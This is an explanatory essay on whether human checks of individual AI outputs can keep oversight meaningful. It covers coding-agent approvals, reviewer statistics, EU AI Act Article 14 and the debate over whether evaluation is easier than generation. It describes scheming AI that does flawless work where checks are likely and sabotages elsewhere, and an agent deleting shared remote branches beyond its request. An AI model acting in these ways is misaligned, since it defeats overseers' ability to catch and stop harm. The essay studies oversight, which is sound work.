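# Whether human checks of individual AI outputs can keep oversight meaningful

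## What it means to check an AI's work case by case

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having people monitor AI systems, correct them and, if necessary, stop them. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and the companies that run chatbots tell users to check the answers. Much of this oversight consists of a person looking at something an AI system has produced and deciding whether to accept it. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe that the burden now falls almost entirely on users.

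An *output* is anything an AI system produces for use, such as an answer, a document, a piece of code, or an action like running a command. *Case-by-case checking* means that a person judges individual outputs and accepts or rejects each one, before or after it takes effect. The opposite extreme is *full trust*, where people let a system's outputs take effect unchecked because they judge the system itself reliable and honest. Most real arrangements fall between the two. The dispute is over whether checking can keep oversight meaningful as systems grow more capable, so that people can still tell bad outputs from good ones and stop the bad ones in time.

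AI agents have sharpened that dispute. An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps and uses tools such as a command line or a web browser, without a person directing each step. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by the programmers' website Stack Overflow in which 31% of developers reported using agents in 2025, and a smaller follow-up in which 59% did in April 2026.

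### One agent, one working day

The following example is an imaginary day in the work of a developer who maintains a company's billing software with Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic. It uses real checkpoints, and *Permission modes*, part of Claude Code's documentation, describes most of them.

A developer asks a coding agent to change how a program stores invoices and to tidy the project. In plan mode, the agent reads files and writes a proposal, but doesn't change the source code until the developer approves. The developer can approve the plan and let the work run, approve it but review each edit, or send it back for more planning. *Waypoint* (2026), which presents a planning tool for coding agents, treats the plan as the boundary between a person's request and autonomous execution. The tool lays out assumptions, decisions and acceptance criteria for the person to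 review. Objecting is easy at this stage because the agent hasn't changed anything yet, but this also means the developer can only inspect a description of the work.

An hour later, the developer gets a prompt to approve a command that would delete a batch of old branches (parallel versions of the code), including some on a server that colleagues share. In Manual mode, the software waits for a yes or no before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The developer has to work out what the command would do from its text, in the middle of other work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a similar case, which the company's engineers adapted from an internal incident log. A user asked the agent to clean up old branches, and it issued a command to delete the remote ones, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic's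 *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject plans far more often than such prompts, so people seem to treat the two differently.

The developer could also have used settings that avoid the question. One lets file edits through for the developer to review afterwards. Another, now the default for interactive sessions, passes actions to a second AI model, a classifier, which blocks those that look dangerous. The developer can also skip nearly all checks. In the last two cases, no person judges the individual command.

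When the agent finishes, the developer opens the diff, which shows every line the agent added or removed. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 63% said they compare agent-written code with the requirements, 56% inspect diffs, and 38% rely on automated tests. About half found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code. A diff shows only changes to the code, so it can miss a command that deleted data or a file read that exposed a password. Reviewing code and approving actions are therefore separate checks, and developers who are careful with one are not reliably careful with the other. Careful code reviewers in the survey were not significantly less likely than the rest to approve some kinds of action without close review.

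The agent's last output is an eleven-page report, requested by the developer, on why some customers abandon a payment halfway. It gives a cause and a recommendation. The developer can follow up a reference, rerun a calculation, or ask whether the conclusion fits what colleagues in sales have noticed, but no test suite can show whether the report is right. Changing how a program stores invoices is close to a *crisp task*, one with clear criteria of success, while the customer study is a *fuzzy task*, where success depends on judgements that experts may disagree about. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, use "fuzzy" more strictly, for tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is also systematically flawed.

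Checking output is only part of supervising an AI agent. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers use their own agents on their own projects and sorted the supervision into seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching, fixing by hand, and updating assets, such as standing guidance, that later tasks can reuse. These stages connect in loops, and a developer who plans carelessly will probably have more to review later.

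### Before or after, the work or its maker

These checks differ most obviously in timing. Someone who checks an action before it takes effect can prevent harm, but has to predict what the action will do. Checking afterwards shows the actual result, but it prevents harm only if somebody can still undo the action or keep its effects from spreading. For example, a reviewer who finds a bad line in an unreleased program can correct it, but one who finds that a command has deleted a customer database with no backup can't recover the data.

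Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers and found oversight at four points: setting limits before the task, planning jointly with the agent, watching in real time, and reviewing the result. The developers rarely watched in real time and talked most about reviewing afterwards. Several also treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what the agent then did. Checking the plan can stand in for checking the work only if the agent followed the plan. The *Waypoint* tool keeps the accepted plan alongside the evidence the agent returns, so a reviewer can at least compare them.

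A check can also examine either the output or the process that produced it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls these output-focused and process-focused evaluation in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025). Both are ways to find out whether the output has some property. In his example, a physicist can read a string theory textbook for mistakes, but most other people can only ask who wrote it and how.

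People can evaluate an AI's work by examining the output itself or the process behind it, such as how developers trained the system, how it has behaved in tests, or what goes on inside it. Case-by-case checking focuses on the output, while full trust rests on what people know about the process, including the system's past record. Carlsmith thinks that most real evaluation, including of human work, mixes the two. A researcher who reads a colleague's paper often has good evidence that the colleague was honestly trying to get it right. Such evidence may be harder to come by with an AI, so the researcher has to rely more on the output, even if it looks the same as a colleague's paper.

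### Catches, misses and false alarms

A *false acceptance* is a bad output that the checker approves. A *false rejection* is a good output that the checker rejects. The *catch rate* is the share of bad outputs that the checker rejects. Suppose the agent produces 200 outputs and 4 are bad. A developer who rejects 3 of the 4 has a catch rate of 75%, with one false acceptance. If the developer also rejects 10 of the 196 good outputs, the false-rejection rate is about 5%.

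The catch rate means little alone, because someone who rejects everything catches every bad output and gets no work done. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, makes this point about exams: a test that counts only catches rewards suspicion. The paper turns to signal detection theory, which separates how well a checker tells bad from good from how ready the checker is to reject. Write $H$ for the catch rate, $F$ for the false-rejection rate, and $\Phi^{-1}$ for the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Then

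$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\right].$$

The quantity $d'$ is the checker's sensitivity. It is zero for a checker who rejects good and bad outputs at the same rate, for instance by tossing a coin. The criterion $c$ is lower for a checker who rejects outputs more readily.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models as overseers, gives the example of a checker that catches 99% of bad outputs but also rejects 58% of good ones. Its $d'$, a measure of how well it tells good outputs from bad, is about 2.1. A checker that catches only 90% of bad outputs but rejects just 10% of good ones has a $d'$ of about 2.6. The second checker is better at telling the two apart, but it misses ten times as many bad outputs. Which checker is preferable depends on how much harm a missed bad output does and how much good work one can accept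 losing.

### The argument that checking is not enough

Developers commonly train AI systems by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's outputs and the training makes highly rated kinds of output more likely. The training therefore targets what people approve of, which overlaps with what is good but can differ from it.

A separate worry is *scheming*, which Bowkis and colleagues define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. A scheming system might do flawless work wherever a check is likely and sabotage the rest.

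A *capability trajectory* is how fast and in what directions AI systems' abilities grow. Coding tools, for example, have gone from suggesting bits of code to carrying out whole tasks across many files. As abilities change, a check that suited earlier systems may no longer be suitable.

A person who checks outputs controls neither the trajectory nor the honesty of the system. The argument that such checking cannot, on its own, keep oversight meaningful has seven premises:

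1. *Checking is not always easier than doing.* People often assume they can recognise good work that they could not have produced. On some tasks, judging the work may take nearly as much skill or time as doing it.
2. *A passed check guarantees less than it seems to.* It covers the properties that somebody thought to look for, in the cases where they looked.
3. *Human attention fails when there is much to check.* Someone who has approved a long run of harmless requests may stop reading them.
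4. *Output and difficulty grow faster than the capacity to check.* Agents can produce more, and harder, work each year, while a reviewer's day stays the same length.
5. *Training for approval breeds errors that pass.* If people reward what they approve, training weeds out the errors they notice and can leave, or even reward, the ones they miss.
6. *A deceptive system can choose where to fail.* Errors that fall at random will sooner or later turn up in a sample. A schemer's errors need not.
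7. *AI help with checking moves the need for trust and does not remove it.* If a second model vets the first, people need some reason to rely on the second.

The first five of these premises can hold even if the system is perfectly honest. Bowkis and colleagues argue, for instance, that handing research on AI safety to AI agents could produce convincing but catastrophically misleading safety assessments even if none of the agents is scheming. The premise about deception applies only if the system is dishonest, or at least if nobody can establish that it is honest. The last premise is necessary because without it one could accept all the others and leave the checking to machines.

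The premises are also matters of degree. Checking an output can sometimes be as hard as producing it, yet may still be far easier most of the time. How far the conclusion holds depends on how often each premise is true, and on whether it is true for the outputs that could do the most damage.

The opposing view is that well-arranged checks let people use systems they do not trust. A bank does not need to establish that every clerk is honest if a second person countersigns large transfers and auditors sample the rest. Anthropic's engineers reason similarly about dangerous actions by agents. They list four possible causes: overeagerness, honest mistakes, hostile instructions planted in something the agent reads, and an agent with a goal of its own. They wrote that they were not seeing the last of these in practice at the time. The remedy in each case is to block the action, which does not require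 knowing the cause.

Mitchell and colleagues discuss two further hopes for human checking, neither of which they fully share: that users will adapt to agents as they once learned how far to trust search engines, and that better explanations, reasoning traces and audit logs will give people what they need to judge well. Someone who holds the opposing view can admit that individual checks fail, even often, because their claim is about how the checking is set up: which outputs reach a person, what information comes with them, and how much harm can follow from the bad outputs that person misses.

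## When human oversight counts as meaningful

A developer can click "yes" on a command without reading it, and the software will still log a human approval. As Mitchell and colleagues point out, having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. The short definition of meaningful oversight is telling bad outputs from good ones and stopping the bad ones in time. This leaves many questions open, such as whether a bored reviewer counts, or one with three seconds to decide. Two more detailed accounts help answer them.

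### What the overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms and takes the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. So an overseer is effective if she is in a position to reduce risk, which the paper argues requires four things.

*Causal power* is the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. An overseer has only a "pseudo-option" if the stop button is broken or if nobody at her workplace acts on her objections. An unattractive option is still real, so an overseer who can stop a whole production line has causal power even if stopping it would be very costly.

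*Epistemic access* means that the overseer knows roughly what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how she could intervene and what would happen if she did. She can be unsure about much of this as long as she knows enough to act well.

*Self-control* means that the overseer can decide on a course of action and follow through, which includes keeping their attention on the task. Sterz and colleagues imagine someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander. This inattention makes the oversight ineffective.

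*Fitting intentions* means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to the interests of users and others. A racist who oversees a university admissions system might meet the other three conditions and still overrule the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

The first half of the short definition, telling bad from good, depends mostly on epistemic access, and the second half depends mostly on causal power. Self-control and fitting intentions determine whether someone who can do both actually does.

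On many philosophical accounts, causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also what make a person morally responsible for an outcome. Sterz and colleagues therefore sum up effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. They treat it as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 seminar by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, adopts the same four conditions and concludes that legal criteria alone can't settle how much is enough, which also requires a value judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

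### Control over the whole system

The other account comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two necessary conditions for a whole system of people and machines to stay under human control.

The *tracking* condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. One illustration of how a system can give correct answers without tracking the relevant facts is an image classifier that separated photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without error. It relied on the snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

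The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her to account for its effects. Suppose that a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The condition fails because no single person has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility.

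The two accounts overlap a lot, but they differ on what role the human must have. Sterz and colleagues describe an overseer. For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the relevant person could be a designer, a commander or a legislator, and they leave open the possibility that a weapon could remain under meaningful human control without anyone approving each attack. If so, case-by-case checking is only one way to keep control.

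They also differ on bad intentions. A commander who seeks an advantage by knowingly using a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war satisfies both tracking and tracing, so she is in control and culpable. But she would fail the requirement of fitting intentions.

### Three hard cases

A reviewer who can reject a command but can't understand it has causal power without epistemic access, so her oversight is ineffective by the four conditions. She could reject everything she doesn't understand, which might be safe, but then she isn't telling bad outputs from good ones, and she will come under pressure to let work through. Her contribution also fails the tracking condition, because her approvals don't depend on whether the command is harmful. The tracing condition may still be met if engineers elsewhere understand the system and accept responsibility for it, but then any control that exists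 lies with them.

A reviewer who understands the system but has only seconds to act is harder to judge. According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who slams the stop button milliseconds before a factory robot would injure a worker has made a real decision. So oversight can be effective on a short deadline when the danger is obvious and pressing one button prevents it, but not when the reviewer first has to work out which files a command will touch. Time pressure then deprives her of epistemic access, and in extreme cases of causal power too, because the chance to intervene passes before she can act.

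Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss airline pilots, who by default defer to an automatic collision-avoidance system in split-second emergencies but can override it. Much of a pilot's responsibility comes before the emergency, when she should check whether the cockpit will allow her to do what she ought to do. She relies on engineers and mechanics because she can't inspect everything herself, so the designers have a duty not to make her checks impossible or unduly difficult. For coding agents, this reasoning suggests putting more effort into deciding beforehand what an agent may do without asking, and less into approval prompts that people answer in two seconds.

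The remaining case is a reviewer who takes the blame for something she could not have seen. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this case after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure over which she had limited control, which protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the level of cooling water in the steam generator tank. The operators had to infer it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. Mistakenly thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed the accident on human error. Elish accepts that the operators made it worse, but she objects that this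 account leaves out the people who designed the control room, the managers who had ignored a recurring fault, and the regulators who paid little attention to maintenance.

Under both accounts, the operators are not fully to blame. They lacked epistemic access, so they were not fully responsible in Sterz and colleagues' sense, and tracing leads back to people who could have given them a better control room. An approval log records only the name of whoever clicked. Overseers may sense the problem themselves. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than those who had one. An employer or a court might still hold the overseer responsible.

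### How much an approval tells us

These conditions are hard to put a number on, but one part of them is easier. If a reviewer approves an output, how much more confident should anyone else be that it is good? The answer depends on how often she approves good outputs compared with bad ones:

$$L = \frac{P(\text{approve} \mid \text{good})}{P(\text{approve} \mid \text{bad})} = \frac{1-F}{1-H},$$

where $H$ is again the catch rate and $F$ the false-rejection rate. Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, an approval multiplies the odds that the output is good by $L$.

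Suppose an agent produces 2,000 outputs and 100 of them are bad, so the odds that a given output is good are 19 to 1. The table compares three hypothetical reviewers.

| Reviewer | Approves good outputs | Approves bad outputs | $L$ | Bad outputs among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 95% | 10% | 9.5 | 10 of 1,815 (0.6%) |
| Indiscriminate | 95% | 95% | 1 | 95 of 1,900 (5%) |
| Severe | 50% | 1% | 50 | 1 of 951 (0.1%) |

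The discerning reviewer's approval raises the odds that an output is good from 19 to 1 to about 180 to 1. The indiscriminate reviewer read 2,000 outputs and rejected 100, but her approval carries no information, because 5% of the outputs she approved are bad, the same share as before her review. The severe reviewer's approval raises the odds the most, but she rejects half of the good outputs.

For a reviewer who approves most good outputs, $L$ depends almost entirely on the share of bad outputs she approves. If the discerning reviewer stopped rejecting good outputs, her ratio would rise only from 9.5 to 10. If she instead cut the share of bad outputs she approves from 10% to 5%, it would double to 19.

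The ratio resembles the philosophical idea of tracking, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. In Nozick's theory, a person knows something only if she would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. In their example, a viewer sees a player reach match point in a tennis final, switches off and concludes that he has won. He does win this year's final, but the viewer saw a replay of last year's, shown because of rain. Her belief is true and well grounded, yet she would have held it even if he had lost. Similarly, a reviewer who approves nearly everything may well be right to approve a particular output, but would have approved it even if it were wrong.

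The ratio measures how well a reviewer can tell good outputs from bad ones, but not whether she can stop the bad ones. A reviewer with a ratio of 50 prevents no harm if her verdict arrives after an irreversible action. The ratio also depends on the kind of error. The same person might have a ratio of 9.5 for wrong invoice totals and close to 1 for a plausible but mistaken business recommendation. Estimating the ratio requires outputs that somebody already knows to be good or bad, for instance because they planted the errors. This is much easier for crisp tasks than for fuzzy ones.

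### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act makes some of these ideas legal duties. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

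Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the danger of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", according to the wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The duty is to enable awareness, but a person can be aware of a bias and still have it. Sterz and colleagues think the clause is out of place because automation bias is only one of many psychological problems that affect overseers. They match most of the article to causal power, epistemic access and self-control, but find little in it that corresponds directly to fitting intentions. They also note that the article requires an understanding of the system's output but doesn't mention its input.

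The strictest rule applies to systems that identify people biometrically. The guide *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that two people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. Separate confirmation matters because if two discerning reviewers made independent errors, their joint approval would have a ratio of 9.5 × 9.5, or about 90. If the second merely countersigned whatever the first had approved, the ratio would stay at 9.5.

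None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in July 2026. Under the amended *Article 113*, the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, apply to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. They apply to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review gives employment, education and credit assessment as examples of Annex III uses, and medical devices and machinery as examples of the products.

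Even then, these duties may not apply to many AI agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. The paper also considers the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

### Does a duty to oversee do any good?

Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that such rules can do harm. He surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, where oversight means human judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. That is close to case-by-case checking, though his evidence comes mainly from predictive tools such as risk scores, not AI agents.

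Green argues first that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them. The research he reviews suggests that they often defer to wrong advice and tend to make decisions worse when they override an algorithm. He then argues that the policies legitimise systems that agencies should have improved or abandoned, because a human reviewer makes a flawed algorithm look safe. The policies also shift blame to frontline staff. After Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the technology companies blamed the investigators, who became the crumple zone in Elish's terms. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible, because they chose to introduce a system that, by the chief's own admission, was wrong 96% of the time.

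Green is also sceptical of a common test for rubber-stamping. Some official guidance treats a human who agrees with the algorithm too often as not really deciding. The indiscriminate reviewer in the table would look quite independent on that test because she rejected 100 outputs, even though 95 of them were good. An excellent reviewer of a system that rarely errs would appear to be rubber-stamping.

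The best reply is that a duty to make oversight effective falls partly on a system's designers, and can force them to change it. Sterz and colleagues warn against dismissing human oversight before anyone has said clearly what would make it work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects their four conditions to the overseer's job, including whether the task is stimulating and leaves her enough autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build in points of friction, and employers to rotate overseers before their attention fails. Green himself sees promise in asking people for a preliminary judgement before they see the algorithm's suggestion.

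The reply's success probably depends on how regulators and courts interpret "effective". If a stop button, a training course and a warning about automation bias are enough, Green's objection stands, and the duty mostly offers protection from blame. If a provider has to show that real overseers catch bad outputs at an acceptable rate, the duty could keep some systems off the market. That requirement would be close to Green's proposal that an agency must publish evidence that its form of oversight works, and win public approval, before adopting an algorithm.

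Even then, two of his worries would remain. First, checking individual outputs perfectly would not fix a system that is unjust when it works as intended, such as one that expands surveillance. Second, governments often adopt algorithms because the algorithms predict better than staff do, then ask the same staff to judge the predictions.

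## Whether checking is easier than doing

Staff who predict less accurately than an algorithm may still be able to judge its predictions, if judging is easier than predicting. Hopes for human checking depend heavily on this idea. A diner can tell that a soup is too salty without knowing how to cook. If the same holds for the work of AI systems, overseers could still tell good results from bad ones even when a system does the task better than they can.

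In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued that "evaluation is easier than generation". This was one of his reasons for optimism about having AI do much of alignment research, the search for ways to make AI systems do what people intend, while people concentrated on evaluating it. Sports fans can follow who is winning a game that they play badly, and shoppers can compare smartphones that they could never build. Companies spend far less time assessing employees than the employees spend working. Leike reasoned that if those assessments were worthless, companies that skipped them would outcompete the rest.

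Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, writes in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that in practical research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

Leike's most precise evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference that had two committees review the same papers. He estimates that a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and that four reviews take about 12 hours in total. The committees agreed on whether to accept or reject a paper 77% of the time, but two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would still agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement also shows only that reviewers share a standard, which may not be a standard of good science. Leike claims only that checking seems to be easier than doing for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

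### What the mathematics settles

The principle has a counterpart in computational complexity theory, which studies how the time a computer needs grows with the size of a problem. Someone looking for two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 could try dividing by each prime number in turn, and would succeed at the twenty-third, 83. Someone who already has the answer, 83 × 97, can check it with one multiplication. The gap widens for longer numbers, because the time needed grows much faster for the known factoring methods on ordinary computers than for multiplication.

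The class NP consists of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence, a certificate, that a computer can check quickly. "Quickly" means in polynomial time: the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Formally, a problem $L$ is in NP if there are a polynomial $p$ and a polynomial-time checking procedure $V$ such that

$$x \in L \iff \text{there is a } w \text{ with } |w| \le p(|x|) \text{ and } V(x,w) = 1.$$

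Here $x$ is a particular question, such as whether 8,051 has a factor between 2 and 90, and $w$ is the certificate, in this case 83. The bars stand for length. The class P consists of the problems that a computer can solve quickly without a certificate. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems are quick to check but not quick to solve. Leike counts this in favour of his principle. Factoring might not be one of them, since it could turn out to be quick to solve even if P ≠ NP.

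The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects that the analogy assumes what it is supposed to show. A problem belongs to NP only if its solutions are easy to check. So P ≠ NP would mean that some of these problems are harder to solve than to check, which is a much narrower claim than Leike's.

Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning it finishes instead of running forever. This is easy, because a single line that prints a word will do. But no procedure can check, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose there were such a procedure, $H$. A programmer could then write a program that runs $H$ on its own code and does the opposite of the result, looping forever if $H$ returns "halts" and stopping if $H$ returns "doesn't halt". $H$ would be wrong about that program.

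But a client who orders a program doesn't have to be able to judge every possible program. If a contractor delivers something so convoluted that nobody can tell whether it halts, she can send it back and ask for something simpler. She will reject some good work this way, like the severe reviewer who approves only half of the good outputs. This works if simple solutions exist and the contractor can't make a bad program look clearly good.

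In one sense, checking the answer to a fixed question can never be harder than finding it, because the checker can work out the answer herself. This doesn't help someone who delegated the work because she couldn't do it.

It is still unknown whether P and NP differ, and neither answer would show how well a manager can judge a business plan. Complexity theory deals with exactly stated problems and with checkers that follow a procedure without error. Wentworth gives an example that doesn't fit these conditions in the discussion of his essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He wants the best refrigerator by the standard of his own long-term values, but he can't write down a test that only the best refrigerator would pass. He concludes that the problem lies outside NP. A commenter replied that it isn't a problem in the mathematical sense. If Wentworth had a quick way to score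 refrigerators, he could score each one and pick the best, which would put the problem in P. He lacks the scoring function, and more computing power wouldn't give him one. Complexity theory therefore doesn't settle whether checking is easier than doing for refrigerators, let alone for research reports.

### Easier than doing, or easy enough

Wentworth thinks that if he picked a random object in his house, such as his keyboard or water bottle, and researched it in depth, he would usually find a flaw he would have paid to avoid. He didn't notice the flaw when he bought the object because he didn't know what to look for, so the manufacturer had no reason to fix it. He expects the same problem with alignment research that people delegate to AI. They don't know what to look for, so the work will be bad where they don't look. He attributes to Christiano the view that verification is generally easy,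 and gives that view almost no credence. He still sees a significant chance that people will succeed in handing most alignment work to AI.

Another commenter on the essay took the optimists to be claiming that delegation makes sense when evaluating the work takes less effort than doing it oneself to the same standard. On this reading, a flawed refrigerator is not a counterexample, because hardly anyone could build a better one.

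The two sides are partly arguing about different claims. The optimists claim that checking work as reliably as the situation demands takes a person less time than doing it, but meaningful oversight requires that she can finish that check in the time she has. If a design takes 1,000 hours to produce and 100 to check properly, a reviewer with 12 hours still can't check it properly. If she lacks the necessary knowledge, even unlimited time may not be enough.

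The history of the four-colour theorem shows that checking can be easier than doing and still be unreliable. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring countries share a colour. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a gap in it. A correct proof came only in 1976, 86 years later, so checking was clearly easier than doing. But experts had still relied on a false proof, even though the standard of success was exact and nobody was trying to deceive them.

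A check must be more reliable when a false acceptance would do more harm. Wentworth has argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers are allowed to miss things. If missing an error carried the death penalty, almost nobody would feel competent to review. One reply was that nobody would dare to write papers under that rule either, which is a fair point about the comparison but doesn't make checking any easier. A decent chance of catching each offence is very useful in work like fraud detection, because it deters people and the losses are usually recoverable, but it isn't enough for an irreversible decision that could be catastrophic.

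### A plan powerful enough to save the world

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks that checking fails for the outputs that matter most. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* is a revised version of a list of dangers he published in 2022. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match or outdo people at most intellectual work. Item 30 on the list concerns what he calls a pivotal act, a single act drastic enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys humanity.

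Yudkowsky starts from the fact that people can't currently perform an act powerful enough to save the world. To plan one, an AI would have to know something they don't, at least that a certain series of actions leads to the result they want. People therefore couldn't work out all the effects of those actions from their own knowledge. An AI whose plans they could fully understand in advance would be much weaker than humans in that field. So he concludes that no output is both checkable by humans and powerful enough to save the world.

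Yudkowsky's argument is incomplete because people can sometimes check an answer they didn't know. Someone who doesn't know the factors of 8,051 can confirm them in seconds. The argument needs the further premise that checking a plan means foreseeing everything it will cause. A factor is a single thing that one can point to, but a plan is safe only if none of its consequences is disastrous, and no single thing shows that. The same is true of software. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike notes that confirming a bug somebody has pointed out is much easier than finding it. Confirming that a program has no bugs is harder, which is why the case for AI critics depends on having them point to particular flaws.

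Yudkowsky compares human checkers to people in the thirteenth century who are shown the design of an air conditioner. They wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because the design depends on physical laws they don't know. They could build one and feel the air, but this would reveal only one of its effects. Even twentieth-century engineers, who understood air conditioners well, used refrigerants for decades before scientists discovered that the chemicals damaged the ozone layer.

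Full foresight is a very demanding standard, though. Engineers approve bridges without foreseeing everything a bridge will cause, because they understand enough to limit the likely harm. Yudkowsky demands more because the AI might be trying to fool its checkers, and he points out that nobody could guarantee full foresight even when checking a hostile human of equal intelligence. The argument in item 30 therefore applies much more strongly to a dishonest system than to an honest one that makes mistakes.

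Christiano calls the claim that humans couldn't verify such plans "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He also rejects the need for a pivotal act. He thinks AI systems could reduce the danger in many smaller ways, such as by advancing alignment research or demonstrating convincingly how risky unaligned AI is. He expects early systems to learn on smaller tasks with quick feedback, then combine those abilities in large projects, which at first involve many people. If he is right, overseers will mostly face a long series of modest outputs. They may be able to check each one even if they couldn't check a single large plan, but they would still need to know whether the outputs work together as intended.

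The two agree on more than this exchange suggests. Christiano also thinks that powerful AI systems may well disempower humanity deliberately, and that no current plan for aligning them is very likely to work without a lot of iteration. He accepts that people will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the highest-level questions, because experience won't correct them in time. This matters for oversight because checks that rest on reasoning alone are the hardest to trust.

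### One missing property and the choice of expert

Wentworth's own argument requires only one property to be hard to check, if people can't survive without it. His candidates include whether a system strategically deceives people, whether it will build another AI, and whether its notion of "human" or "dead" carries over to new situations the way people's notions do.

Suppose a proposal needs ten properties to be safe. A reviewer can judge nine of them perfectly but can only guess at the tenth, so among proposals that pass on the nine, she is as likely to approve one that lacks it as one that has it. If a fifth of those proposals lack the tenth property, then a fifth of the ones she approves will be unsafe, despite her perfect judgment of the other nine.

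Defenders of checking answer that "hard to verify" covers a wide range, and that people can detect some forms of strategic deception. If developers catch a model in simple kinds of deception, they learn that their training method tends to produce deceptive models, and they can change the method or stop. This is a good answer, but it gives up part of the original claim, because the defence now relies on evidence about the training process and not on checking outputs alone. It also leaves a disagreement about stakes, since a method that catches most failures will do little to reassure someone who thinks a single undetected one would be fatal.

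Wentworth thinks that a client who hires an expert to judge the work only moves the difficulty to choosing the expert, because much of expertise lies in knowing which questions to ask, and people without expertise can't tell who is asking the right ones. A business owner who can't program will notice that the app she paid for is slow, but she still won't know which developer to hire next, and she has to pay for another app each time she tries one. A comment on *the case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* makes the same point about a client who wants a design for a fusion power generator but doesn't understand her own needs well enough to question it. She might confirm that it produces electricity and never ask whether someone could turn it into a bomb.

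Checking can be easier than doing. President Kennedy couldn't have designed a rocket, but everyone could see whether the astronauts reached the moon and came back. Few people could develop a vaccine, but many more can run a trial that shows whether it works. The researchers who would put an AI's alignment ideas into practice are experts, and they already adopt ideas from other laboratories that they would not have come up with themselves.

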